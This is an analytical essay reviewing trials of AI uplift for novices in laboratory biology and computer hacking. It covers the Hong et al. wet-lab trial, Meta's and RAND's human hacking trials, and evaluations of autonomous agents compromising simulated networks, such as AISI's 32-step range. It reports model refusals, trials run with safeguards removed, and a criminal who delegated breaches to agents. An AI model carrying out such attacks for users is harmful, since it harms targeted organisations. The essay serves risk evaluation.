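Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

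Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on a procedure from virus research, using low-risk materials. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the stocked materials they needed. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%), with P = 0.759. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

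| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory exercise | 82% | 78% |
| First core task (cell culture) | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up measurement | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of those without, which was a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it provides only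 tentative evidence.

Active Site attributes the low overall completion rate to the chances of success multiplying across tasks. If success at each core task were independent, the rates in the table would give an overall completion rate of about 2% with models and 1% without. The actual rates were higher, partly because only people who had passed the first task could attempt the third, and probably also because the same capable people tended to pass everything. With so few finishers, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially.

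Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is more informative about large effects, because the interval for the main outcome ends at 2.62. That excludes the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of an effect that would matter for safety.

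In a survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without, so the result surprised most of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Repeating the trial would be useful because models have changed a lot. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors counted four new leading models released during the trial.

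### Tacit knowledge or wrong advice

The obvious explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, since a written answer can describe how to handle delicate material without teaching the physical movements. This fits with participants in both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys such skills better than text.

*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that AI helps working researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere. These researchers already have the manual skills, so beginners' lack of them can't be the only obstacle.

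Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the chats and notebooks from the second core task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) and found another cause. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right components from a list and the right method of combining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

Of the 77 people who had models, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right components. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong components and then used them. By the new count, only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are assumed to have been able to succeed.

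The 41% may overstate what the others could have done, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But many people did fail before their manual skill mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift even if AI does not improve manual skill.

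The cell culture result also suggests that a need for tacit knowledge does not always stop novices. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but 55% of the novices managed it with only the internet. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own laboratory experience that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as a protection. The low success rates on the later tasks suggest that inexperience still keeps most people from succeeding within eight weeks, though a determined person could keep trying for longer.

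### How biology differs from software

In the 2024 interview with Filan, Ladish, who had spent a year or two on biosecurity policy, compares hacking with biology. When Filan asks whether making ransomware takes anything more than a laptop and some cables, Ladish says it doesn't, because in hacking "knowledge is the whole thing". He adds that hackers get feedback much faster and that their experiments are much cheaper. For these reasons, he was more confident that AI would become dangerous in hacking than in biology.

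Ladish's claim is slightly too strong, since an attacker also needs time and a target that doesn't notice the attempts. The claim is also about physical barriers rather than breadth. A task can require nothing but knowledge and still be narrow, if one public page contains all of that knowledge.

Hacking and biology also differ in the materials they require, which has nothing to do with breadth. A hacker can download most tools, while someone working in biology has to obtain supplies and set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues left both steps out of their trial, so even the participants who completed it had not shown that they could do the whole job on their own.

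Tacit knowledge is also separate from breadth, because a skill that takes practice is hard to look up however many such skills a task needs. Software exploitation involves some tacit knowledge, but beginners can practise it at home.

The speed of feedback is harder to classify. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Feedback speed is separate from breadth but can add to its effect, because the more pieces of knowledge a task needs, the more of them can be wrong, and the more a person gains from discovering errors quickly.

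The number of motivated attackers affects how much harm uplift does, but not the uplift itself. Ladish thinks the main obstacle to bioterrorism is that few capable people want to commit mass murder. By contrast, plenty of people want to make money from ransomware.

Biology is an enormous field and may not be a narrow subject. People with only the internet got about 5% of Zhang and colleagues' questions right, so the answers can't have been easy to find. Breadth seems to be a property of tasks more than of fields. One biological task may depend on a single paper and another on hundreds, and the same is true of software. If most of the benchmark questions were broad in this sense, the argument from breadth predicts the large gain from models, and biology is a poor example of a narrow subject.

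### Separating breadth from physical work

The two trials used similar models in the same field and got very different results, so the breadth of the field can't explain the difference. Physical work is the most likely reason, but the trials also differed in their participants, scoring and length.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Amazon, compared several fields but included no physical work. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. Some had a language model from the start, some had only the internet, and some began with the internet and revised their plans with a model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

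A gain counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

Nobody did physical work in any of the four fields, so the difficulty of that work alone can't explain the differences between them, although the graders did consider how likely each step was to succeed in practice. The quality of the model's instructions doesn't explain the differences either. Experts rated the instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

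Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model's abilities interact with the structure of knowledge in each field. This is close to the argument from breadth, but they didn't measure how scattered the knowledge in each field was, and it would be easy to come up with an explanation that fits the results afterwards.

A better trial would vary breadth and physical work independently. Researchers could take one computer task and one harmless laboratory task, and give a random half of the participants in each a file with all the sources they need. Half of the people with the file, and half of those without it, would also get a model. If collating the sources matters, the model should help people with the file less than people without it, in both settings. If physical work is the main barrier, the model should help only a little in the laboratory, with or without the file.

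The models would need to receive the same file as the people, to avoid the confusion in Long-Form Virology. Roughly half of participants should be able to complete the tasks, because too few people completed those in the laboratory trial for it to reveal much. The software half would be fairly easy to run, since the designer of a CTF challenge knows exactly what knowledge it requires.

### People with some training

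Both main trials tested novices, who may not be the people to worry about most in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trained person might also have noticed the wrong advice that misled many participants in the laboratory.

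Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped. They could check this only for cell culture, and only among people who all had very little experience, so their result provides almost no evidence about graduates. METR accepts that the trial covers a single threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and calls for trials with experts. Such trials would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

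Training doesn't guarantee success either. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and members with doctorates. In a discussion with Filan, Ladish says he would have predicted a much higher death toll from such a group.

The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. This case is stronger in software, where many people have a motive to attack and can profit from many small successes. In biology, few people have the motive and a single success could be catastrophic, so helping one partly trained person past a specific obstacle may matter more than helping thousands of novices get a few steps further.

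## Trials in which people attacked practice systems with a chatbot's help

In 2024 Meta released Llama 3 405B, a large model that anyone could download, and studied whether it made people better at breaking into computers. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) report the results for 62 Meta employees in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person had an hour to attack a machine on Hack The Box, a hacking practice site, with search engines but no language model. They then had an hour to attack another machine of similar difficulty with Llama available in a chat window.

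The study divided an attack into four phases: exploring the network, identifying a vulnerability, exploiting it and gaining further privileges. It compared how many phases people completed in each hour and how long they took.

| Group | Phases completed with the model | Time per phase with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-experts | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less |
| Security experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

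None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert completed all four phases in either hour. The 22% gain is also relative, so if non-experts completed one phase on average without the model, it would be about a fifth of a phase. Wan and colleagues add that the phases non-experts completed faster with the model wouldn't have taken them much longer without it.

Non-experts said the model reduced their mental effort and that they felt they learned faster. The experts' comments were more mixed. One wrote that the model was good at weighing possible next steps but "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt". If that was typical, Llama was weak at the part of collation that beginners most need, fitting general knowledge to a particular machine.

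### What the fixed order hides

Everyone in Meta's study spent the first hour working without Llama and the second hour working with it. The practice from the first hour should have improved their results in the second, whether or not Llama helped. Other things probably made those results worse. Some people were short of time because the session ran into their meetings, and some let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have the complete output. One answer shown in the paper took 37 seconds to generate, and twenty answers of that length would take about 12 minutes of the hour.

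No group spent both hours without the model, so nobody knows how much the non-experts would have improved from practice alone. The experts can't serve as that comparison group, because a beginner learns much more from an hour's practice than a professional does. The second machine may also have been a little easier or harder than the first. Some of these influences raise the estimate and others lower it, so the 22% could be too high or too low.

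Meta could have removed much of this problem by having a random half of the participants start with the model and by varying which machine came first. Practice would then have helped both conditions about equally. Participants who used the model in the first hour could still have applied what they learned from it in the second, which is a good reason to use separate groups, as RAND later did.

An early assessment by the UK's AI safety institute reached a similar conclusion. Verdict reported that the institute found models faster than web searches, but in many cases they gave users broadly the same level of information. Models have improved so much since then that neither result is a good guide to current ones.

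### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute later commissioned a larger trial from RAND, because researchers knew little about how AI affects attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, giving a random half access to AI. The participants stood in for lower-skilled attackers and fell into skill tiers, from novices to more technical people. According to Sperisen and colleagues, some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, but they weren't as skilled as the professional hackers in Meta's study.

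Participants tried to complete three attack chains, each a series of questions leading from the start of an attack to its goal. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours for the harder ones. Those with AI used chatbots based on leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

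Aguirre and colleagues ran a much better test than Meta's, with two and a half times as many people, separate groups, far more time and stronger models. Even so, the estimated uplift on complete attack chains was generally not statistically significant in any skill tier.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
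| Speed-up from AI among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The speed differences weren't significant either, and they were measured only among people who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish, the real speed-up could be larger than 2.2 times, but with few finishers, that estimate could just as easily be due to chance.

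RAND describes novices' larger gains as limited evidence of "skill-levelling", in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger people. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a similar pattern in competition data, where teams with AI had the largest advantage among lower-ranked teams.

RAND's summary describes the control groups only as having no access to AI. Uplift is supposed to be a gain over the other resources people have, so it matters that we can't tell how much of the 18 points a search engine could have provided. The trial also used several models. Sonnet 3.7 was already several months old when the trial began, so an average over all the models probably understates what the best of them could do.

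### What a result without significance rules out

A difference is not statistically significant when chance alone could fairly easily have produced one as large, but the true difference may still be substantial. A trial rules out only effects that don't fit its data, and a wide range of effects fits the data from a trial of this size.

In an invented example with a plausible number of people, 40 novices have AI and 40 don't, and 38% of the first group and 20% of the second complete the easiest chain. This produces RAND's gap of 18 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 38 points. AI might therefore have made no difference or almost tripled the completion rate.

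The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because both gains are uncertain. Suppose the trial also had 80 technical participants, and AI raised their completion rate from 50% to 55%. The novices' gain would be 13 points larger, with an interval from about −16 to 42 points, so we couldn't tell which group gained more.

The harder chains are better evidence of how many people can succeed. If none of 40 novices with AI completed a chain, the true completion rate is very unlikely to be above about 7%. So chatbots from mid-2025 did not enable most beginners to carry out these attacks within the time allowed. But if nobody in either group finishes, the ratio U between the two success rates could be almost anything. For example, AI might have raised a novice's chances from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, and a trial this small would probably have missed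 it.

This makes it awkward to apply the test proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues, who want trials to be able to detect something like a fivefold gain. If more than 20% of novices can complete the easiest chain on their own, a fivefold gain would exceed 100%. A gain that large is possible on the harder chains, but too few people finish them to measure it. The ideal chain would be one that perhaps 5% or 10% of novices can complete without AI, and the trial would need several hundred novices.

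Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. One of them warned that researchers can only study a restricted set of routes to a harmful outcome, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. This warning applies especially to a broad subject like software exploitation. RAND tested three chains, while a real attacker can choose among a huge number of targets and methods and will look for one that suits the help available.

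A null result can still be useful. METR points out in its post on the biology trial that the trial established how well novices do, which had been a major point of disagreement. RAND's trial similarly showed for hacking that nearly everyone who attempted the harder chains in late 2025 failed, including fairly technical people with AI.

### Early-stage and execution uplift

The novices' gains in RAND's trial were strongest on the first questions of the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as distinct from "execution" uplift, which would help at every stage. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue.

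A hypothetical chain of five questions shows how the two kinds of uplift produce different patterns. In the first case, AI raises the chance of passing each question from 70% to 85%. In the second, AI raises the chance of passing the first question from 50% to 80% but does not help with the other four, where everyone has an 80% chance of passing each one.

| Share of people who have passed | Question 1 | Questions 1 to 3 | All five |
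|---|---|---|---|
| Equal help throughout, without AI | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| Equal help throughout, with AI | 85% | 61% | 44% |
| Help at the start only, without AI | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| Help at the start only, with AI | 80% | 51% | 33% |

With equal help throughout, the ratio between the groups grows from 1.2 after the first question to 2.6 after the last, but with help only at the start it stays at 1.6. If the simple version of the argument from breadth were right, the ratio should grow, because each further piece of knowledge is another chance for AI to help. RAND's result looks more like help at the start, which counts against that version.

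Part of the reason a chatbot helps most at the beginning may be that getting started is unusually hard for a novice. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, a case study of a beginner working with AI, Schachner and Wachter (2026) attribute the steep barriers in CTFs to complicated sets of tools and opaque ways of working. A chatbot can explain what a tool is for and how to run it, which are questions with standard answers. Later questions depend more on what the person has found on the particular system, and the chatbot has this information only if the person reports it well.

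The pattern may also come partly from who reaches the later questions. In a hypothetical group, half the novices are strong and half are weak. Without AI, only the strong ones pass the first question, and 80% of them pass the second. With AI, everyone passes the first question, and the chance of passing the second rises from 80% to 90% for strong novices and from 30% to 50% for weak ones. Among people who reach the second question, the pass rate is therefore 80% without AI and 70% with it, even though AI improved everyone's chances. Comparing only those people would wrongly suggest that AI stopped helping after the first question. Counting everyone who started the chain avoids this mistake, because 70% pass both questions with AI and 40% do without it.

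Counting completed steps also lets a small trial detect help that doesn't get people to the end of a task. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) compared novices who had code written by mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. The 38 participants made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

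A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, the value for no effect. Che and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to having only eight tasks. That seems right, but with so few tasks, the result also might not hold for a different set.

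The weaker performers in the study apparently gained most. Among people who did tasks in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who ranked low partly because of a bad day or an unlucky task would tend to do better the next time with or without AI.

### Does the pattern fit moderate breadth?

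In the p^k model, a novice's chance of completing a task is p^k, where k is the number of pieces of knowledge the task needs and p is the chance of getting each one. A chatbot's help adds the most percentage points on tasks of moderate breadth in this model. The novices in RAND's trial gained most on the easiest chain and almost nothing on the harder ones. This roughly fits the model if even the easiest chain was moderately broad for a beginner.

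Suppose a harder chain needs three times as many pieces of knowledge as the easiest one. Cubing the invented completion rates of 20% and 38% then gives 0.8% without AI and 5.5% with it. The gain from AI falls from 18 percentage points to under 5, but the ratio of the two rates rises from 1.9 to almost 7. With 40 people in each group, we would expect no completions without AI and about two with it. AI could therefore make the largest relative difference on the harder chains even if almost nobody in the trial finished them.

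The results for RAND's technical participants fit the model less well. With the numbers used earlier to illustrate the model, experts gain more percentage points than novices once a task needs 24 pieces or more, but these participants gained almost nothing on the harder chains. They weren't experts, so giving them a lower p could make the model fit. Because the model can be adjusted this way to fit either result, the trial is a weak test of it.

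A bigger problem is that nobody counted how many pieces of knowledge each of RAND's chains needed. The chains differed in difficulty, but a chain can be difficult because it needs many pieces of knowledge or because it needs a single very obscure piece. Almost any kind of help would also produce this pattern. A good textbook, or a friend who had done the course, would probably help beginners most on a task just beyond them and hardly at all on one far beyond them. The smaller gain among technical participants on the easiest chain might only mean that many of them could already complete it.

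The comparison with biology doesn't support the argument from breadth much either. RAND's trial and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues both found signs of help at particular steps, no clear effect on finishing the whole job, and very few people who finished the hard parts. If chatbots had already made collation easy in mid-2025, one would expect software novices to have gained clearly more than people in a laboratory. The clearest gains came from the trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices answered biology questions at a computer.

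The human trials in software are compatible with the argument from breadth but do little to support it. At most, they suggest that access to scattered knowledge through a chatbot wasn't enough for a novice to complete a long attack.

### Motivation

RAND attributes the early gains partly to motivation, which is a serious alternative to the idea that AI supplied missing knowledge. Someone who has never hacked anything and can't understand the first question may stop trying. A chatbot always has a suggestion, so the person keeps going.

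Paskov and colleagues explain that researchers can't hide from participants whether they are using a chatbot, so the results partly reflect what participants expect AI to do for them. Someone with GPT-5 may believe the task is possible, while someone without it may feel disadvantaged.

A company under attack has little reason to care whether AI gave the intruder knowledge or encouragement. RAND advises security teams to prepare for attackers who are more persistent because of AI. But the difference matters a great deal to the argument that AI helps novices more in a broad subject, because encouragement should help just as much in a narrow one.

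Motivation could bias the estimates in either direction. Paskov and colleagues note that the people who matter most, such as real criminals, are often impossible to recruit, and that the students or professionals who replace them have different incentives. A criminal who expects to make money might get past the first question without AI by spending a weekend on it, in which case the trial overstates AI's effect on that person. The trial would understate the effect on a bored teenager who gave up even sooner than a study volunteer.

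A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could give some people in the control group the answer to the first question, with no further help. If they got about as far as people with a chatbot, the main benefit of AI would be getting beginners started. If they fell behind again on later questions, AI would be helping throughout. Another group could have a human coach who offers only encouragement, which would show how far people get on persistence alone.

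### Refusals

In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one question. Of those, 40% (about one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that the refusals made participants less efficient, but they don't estimate what the uplift would have been without them. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't wouldn't provide that estimate, because the two groups probably asked for different things. More ambitious participants, for example, may have met more refusals because they got further.

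The trial therefore measured chatbots together with their safeguards. This suits the question of what a novice can do with a commercial product, but it is a poor guide to models that people can download and run without the same restrictions. The trials also differ in which safeguards they left in place. Hong and colleagues removed the usual safety filters in their biology trial, and Meta tested Llama without its separate protective software.

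Refusal rates can also change during a study. A researcher working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that nominally the same model had begun to refuse much more often after an update, and the researchers no longer had access to the earlier version. RAND's trial lasted about five months, long enough for this to be a concern. If safeguards tightened over that time, people who took part in January used a slightly different tool from those who took part in September.

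### Weak use of the chatbot

A novice may be unable to get the knowledge they need out of a chatbot, even if the chatbot has it. One AI company researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects little uplift for a complete novice who has never used generative AI, but thinks the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. If that is right, a trial of today's beginners underestimates what beginners will be able to do later, even if the models don't change.

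In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed study of how people use chatbots for hacking. At a 24-hour university capture-the-flag (CTF) contest with 17 new challenges, they gave 41 of the competitors an assistant that ran on Anthropic's models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. They then analysed 2,299 messages from the 38 people whose conversations they collected.

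Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work by trial and error with the assistant, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a short instruction to solve it. People usually ran whatever the assistant suggested, typically reporting the output 23 seconds later, and rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought that users had become an interface between the model and the computer and didn't seem to assess the steps themselves.

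Participants with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the chatbot, compared with 27% for those with little. Model errors were more common in conversations with inexperienced users (42%) than with experts (17%). Refusals also mostly affected inexperienced users, who encountered 91% of the errors caused by safeguards.

When a hard challenge went wrong, people with little security knowledge tended to fall into what the reviewer called "rabbit holes". They left out something important at the start, the model took a wrong approach, and they kept refining it. Stronger players told the model what they suspected and gave it details it couldn't otherwise have had, such as an odd delay in a server's replies. Some of the weakest players kept resubmitting the whole challenge, which worked only 13% of the time.

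One participant did much better than this. User 21 reported no experience in any area of the competition, but asked the assistant a series of questions to understand each problem, using the answers in the next request. User 21 solved several challenges, finished second among the people with no experience, and later said that the greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask. This suggests that a chatbot removes only part of the work of collation, because a novice who no longer has to search through dozens of pages still has to recognise which facts about the target are worth mentioning.

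Experience with AI seemed to make up for some missing security knowledge. Among people with little security expertise but a lot of AI experience, 91% solved more than one challenge, while 85% of those who lacked both solved one or none. Tang and colleagues conclude that AI can fill gaps in a user's knowledge, but the evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. They measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person said they had already solved with AI, so people who scored highly had also practised solving such challenges. The first group appears to have had only eleven people, judging by its percentages. The study also didn't assign competitors to groups at random, and the more persistent ones may have been better at everything.

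Poor use of the chatbot is still a plausible reason for RAND's modest results, and it fits the early gains particularly well. A novice can copy the first question into a chatbot without understanding it, and the chatbot has all the information it needs. By the fifth question, a good answer depends on what happened in the previous four, and the novice has to decide what to pass on. The trial by Che and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because its participants were given code a model had already written and still got less than one step further on average. Better prompting might therefore have helped RAND's novices only a little, since they still had to run each step and deal with failures themselves. When RAND later gave the same challenges to newer models working as agents, without a person relaying messages, the agents solved all of them.

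## AI agents that carry out the attack themselves

In June 2026 RAND published a retest in which Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from its human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved all of them, each in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model use. Almost no one in the human trial had solved the harder challenges, even among technical people who had a chatbot and eight hours to work.

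Sperisen and colleagues wrote prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and otherwise did little except step in when a program hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges.

That seems plausible, but researchers supervised the agent in the retest, and no novices took part. The researchers knew the challenges and knew that each had a solution. A novice might never manage to install the agent, or might give up on it when it had only stalled. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installation may still daunt some non-technical people, but add that a chatbot can help.

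RAND's retest both used models about half a year newer than the best chatbots in the trial and let them act as agents, so it doesn't show how far novices would have got with Opus 4.6 as a chatbot. In at least one run, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so the reported times and costs may be slightly too low. Sperisen and colleagues treat that reuse as a warning about systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an intrusion.

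### What is left for the person

An agent acts, reads the result and tries again by itself, so the person using it no longer has to understand or apply the knowledge the model has gathered. That person still needs access to a capable model and a way to reach the target, and must choose a goal, pay for the computing and occasionally restart something.

Suppose an agent working alone completes a task with probability q, and a novice manages to install it, direct it and keep it running with probability s. The novice then succeeds with probability s × q. Breadth affects q, because the agent still needs all the pieces of knowledge. It hardly affects s, because installing a program is the same job whether the attack needs three pieces or sixty, so the novice in effect has only a narrow subject to learn.

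With invented values of 0.5 for s and 0.8 for q, the novice succeeds 40% of the time. If the agent could keep q at 0.8 on a sixty-piece task, the novice's chance would still be 40%, compared with 4.6% in the earlier illustration, where the novice had to obtain each piece with AI's help.

Tests of agents working alone can show whether q stays high on long tasks. They reveal little about what a novice can do with a chatbot, because that depends so much on how the novice uses it, but they come much closer to measuring what a novice can do with an agent. The main unknown in that case is s.

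AI companies now also describe the danger as people delegating attacks to AI. OpenAI places a model in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Some criminals already work roughly this way. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often gave agents vague prompts and let them work out the missing details.

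### Agents that needed a public description

Two years earlier, agents depended heavily on someone else's description of the flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) studied publicly known flaws that some owners haven't patched. They reproduced 15 of these in isolated systems and gave a GPT-4 agent the tools to attack them. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when it also had the public description of the flaw, but only one (7%) without it.

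The 87% is the share of flaws that the agent exploited at least once in five attempts. It succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. Each attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with the $25 that Fang and colleagues estimated for half an hour of an expert's time. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, failed on every flaw even with the description.

Of the 15 flaws, 11 became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those, so memory can't explain most of its success. The agent could search the web, though, and may have found some of the knowledge it needed there.

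This is an unusually clean test of how much one document helps, since the agent and the targets stayed the same. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. It also didn't search longer to make up for the missing description, averaging about 21 actions without it and 24 with it. Fang and colleagues suspect this was partly because the model could handle only a limited amount of text at once.

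The agent learned from the description how the flaw worked and that this target had it. Matching a known flaw to a machine is a large part of an expert's contribution to an attack, and the researchers had already done it. A novice using the GPT-4 agent would have needed to find the right description first.

AI agents became capable of long attacks somewhat later. In 2025 Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. On their own, the models completed none of the attacks. With a toolkit that translated their plans into working commands, they fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. The instructions covered only the toolkit, the scenario and the goal, so the operator needed little skill. However, the researchers had built some of the toolkit specifically for these scenarios. Experts had therefore done part of the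 collation beforehand, as they had for the ready-made tools that script kiddies used.

Early in 2026, experts still thought AI could not carry out long attacks reliably without human help, according to TechInformed's account of the International AI Safety Report. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. RAND's retest and the results below show that this judgement is out of date, at least for practice targets.

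### Thirty-two steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the change using a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours to complete the attack, and later raised the estimate to 20.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, giving each a budget of 10 million tokens. Over that period, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 to 9.8.

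Larger token budgets also helped. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds a roughly similar number of steps, so each further step takes more tokens. But AISI points out that letting a model run for longer requires no technical sophistication. A novice can therefore make up for some missing skill with a small amount of money. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

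The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that these would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full attack. The completed steps would therefore take an expert an average of about 16 minutes each, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

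| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be chance. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second range, which no model had done before.

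Such jumps don't require a huge improvement at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to pass each one 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. Cutting the rate of unrecoverable failures by a little more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6% per step, would therefore double the number of complete attacks. Here the same p^k arithmetic favours an attacker whose agent is steadily improving.

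The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models of February 2026 completed only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average. The April version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so its failure is weak evidence that it can't attack industrial systems themselves. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

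Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models do best on software resembling their training material, such as major browsers and popular web frameworks. On that view, Mythos Preview should be weakest on specialised systems such as industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking software, where an attacker's own expertise would still matter. Cooling Tower, a simulated plant, suggests that industrial systems aren't completely out of agents' reach, but one simulation can't represent the variety of real plants.

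### Engineers without security training

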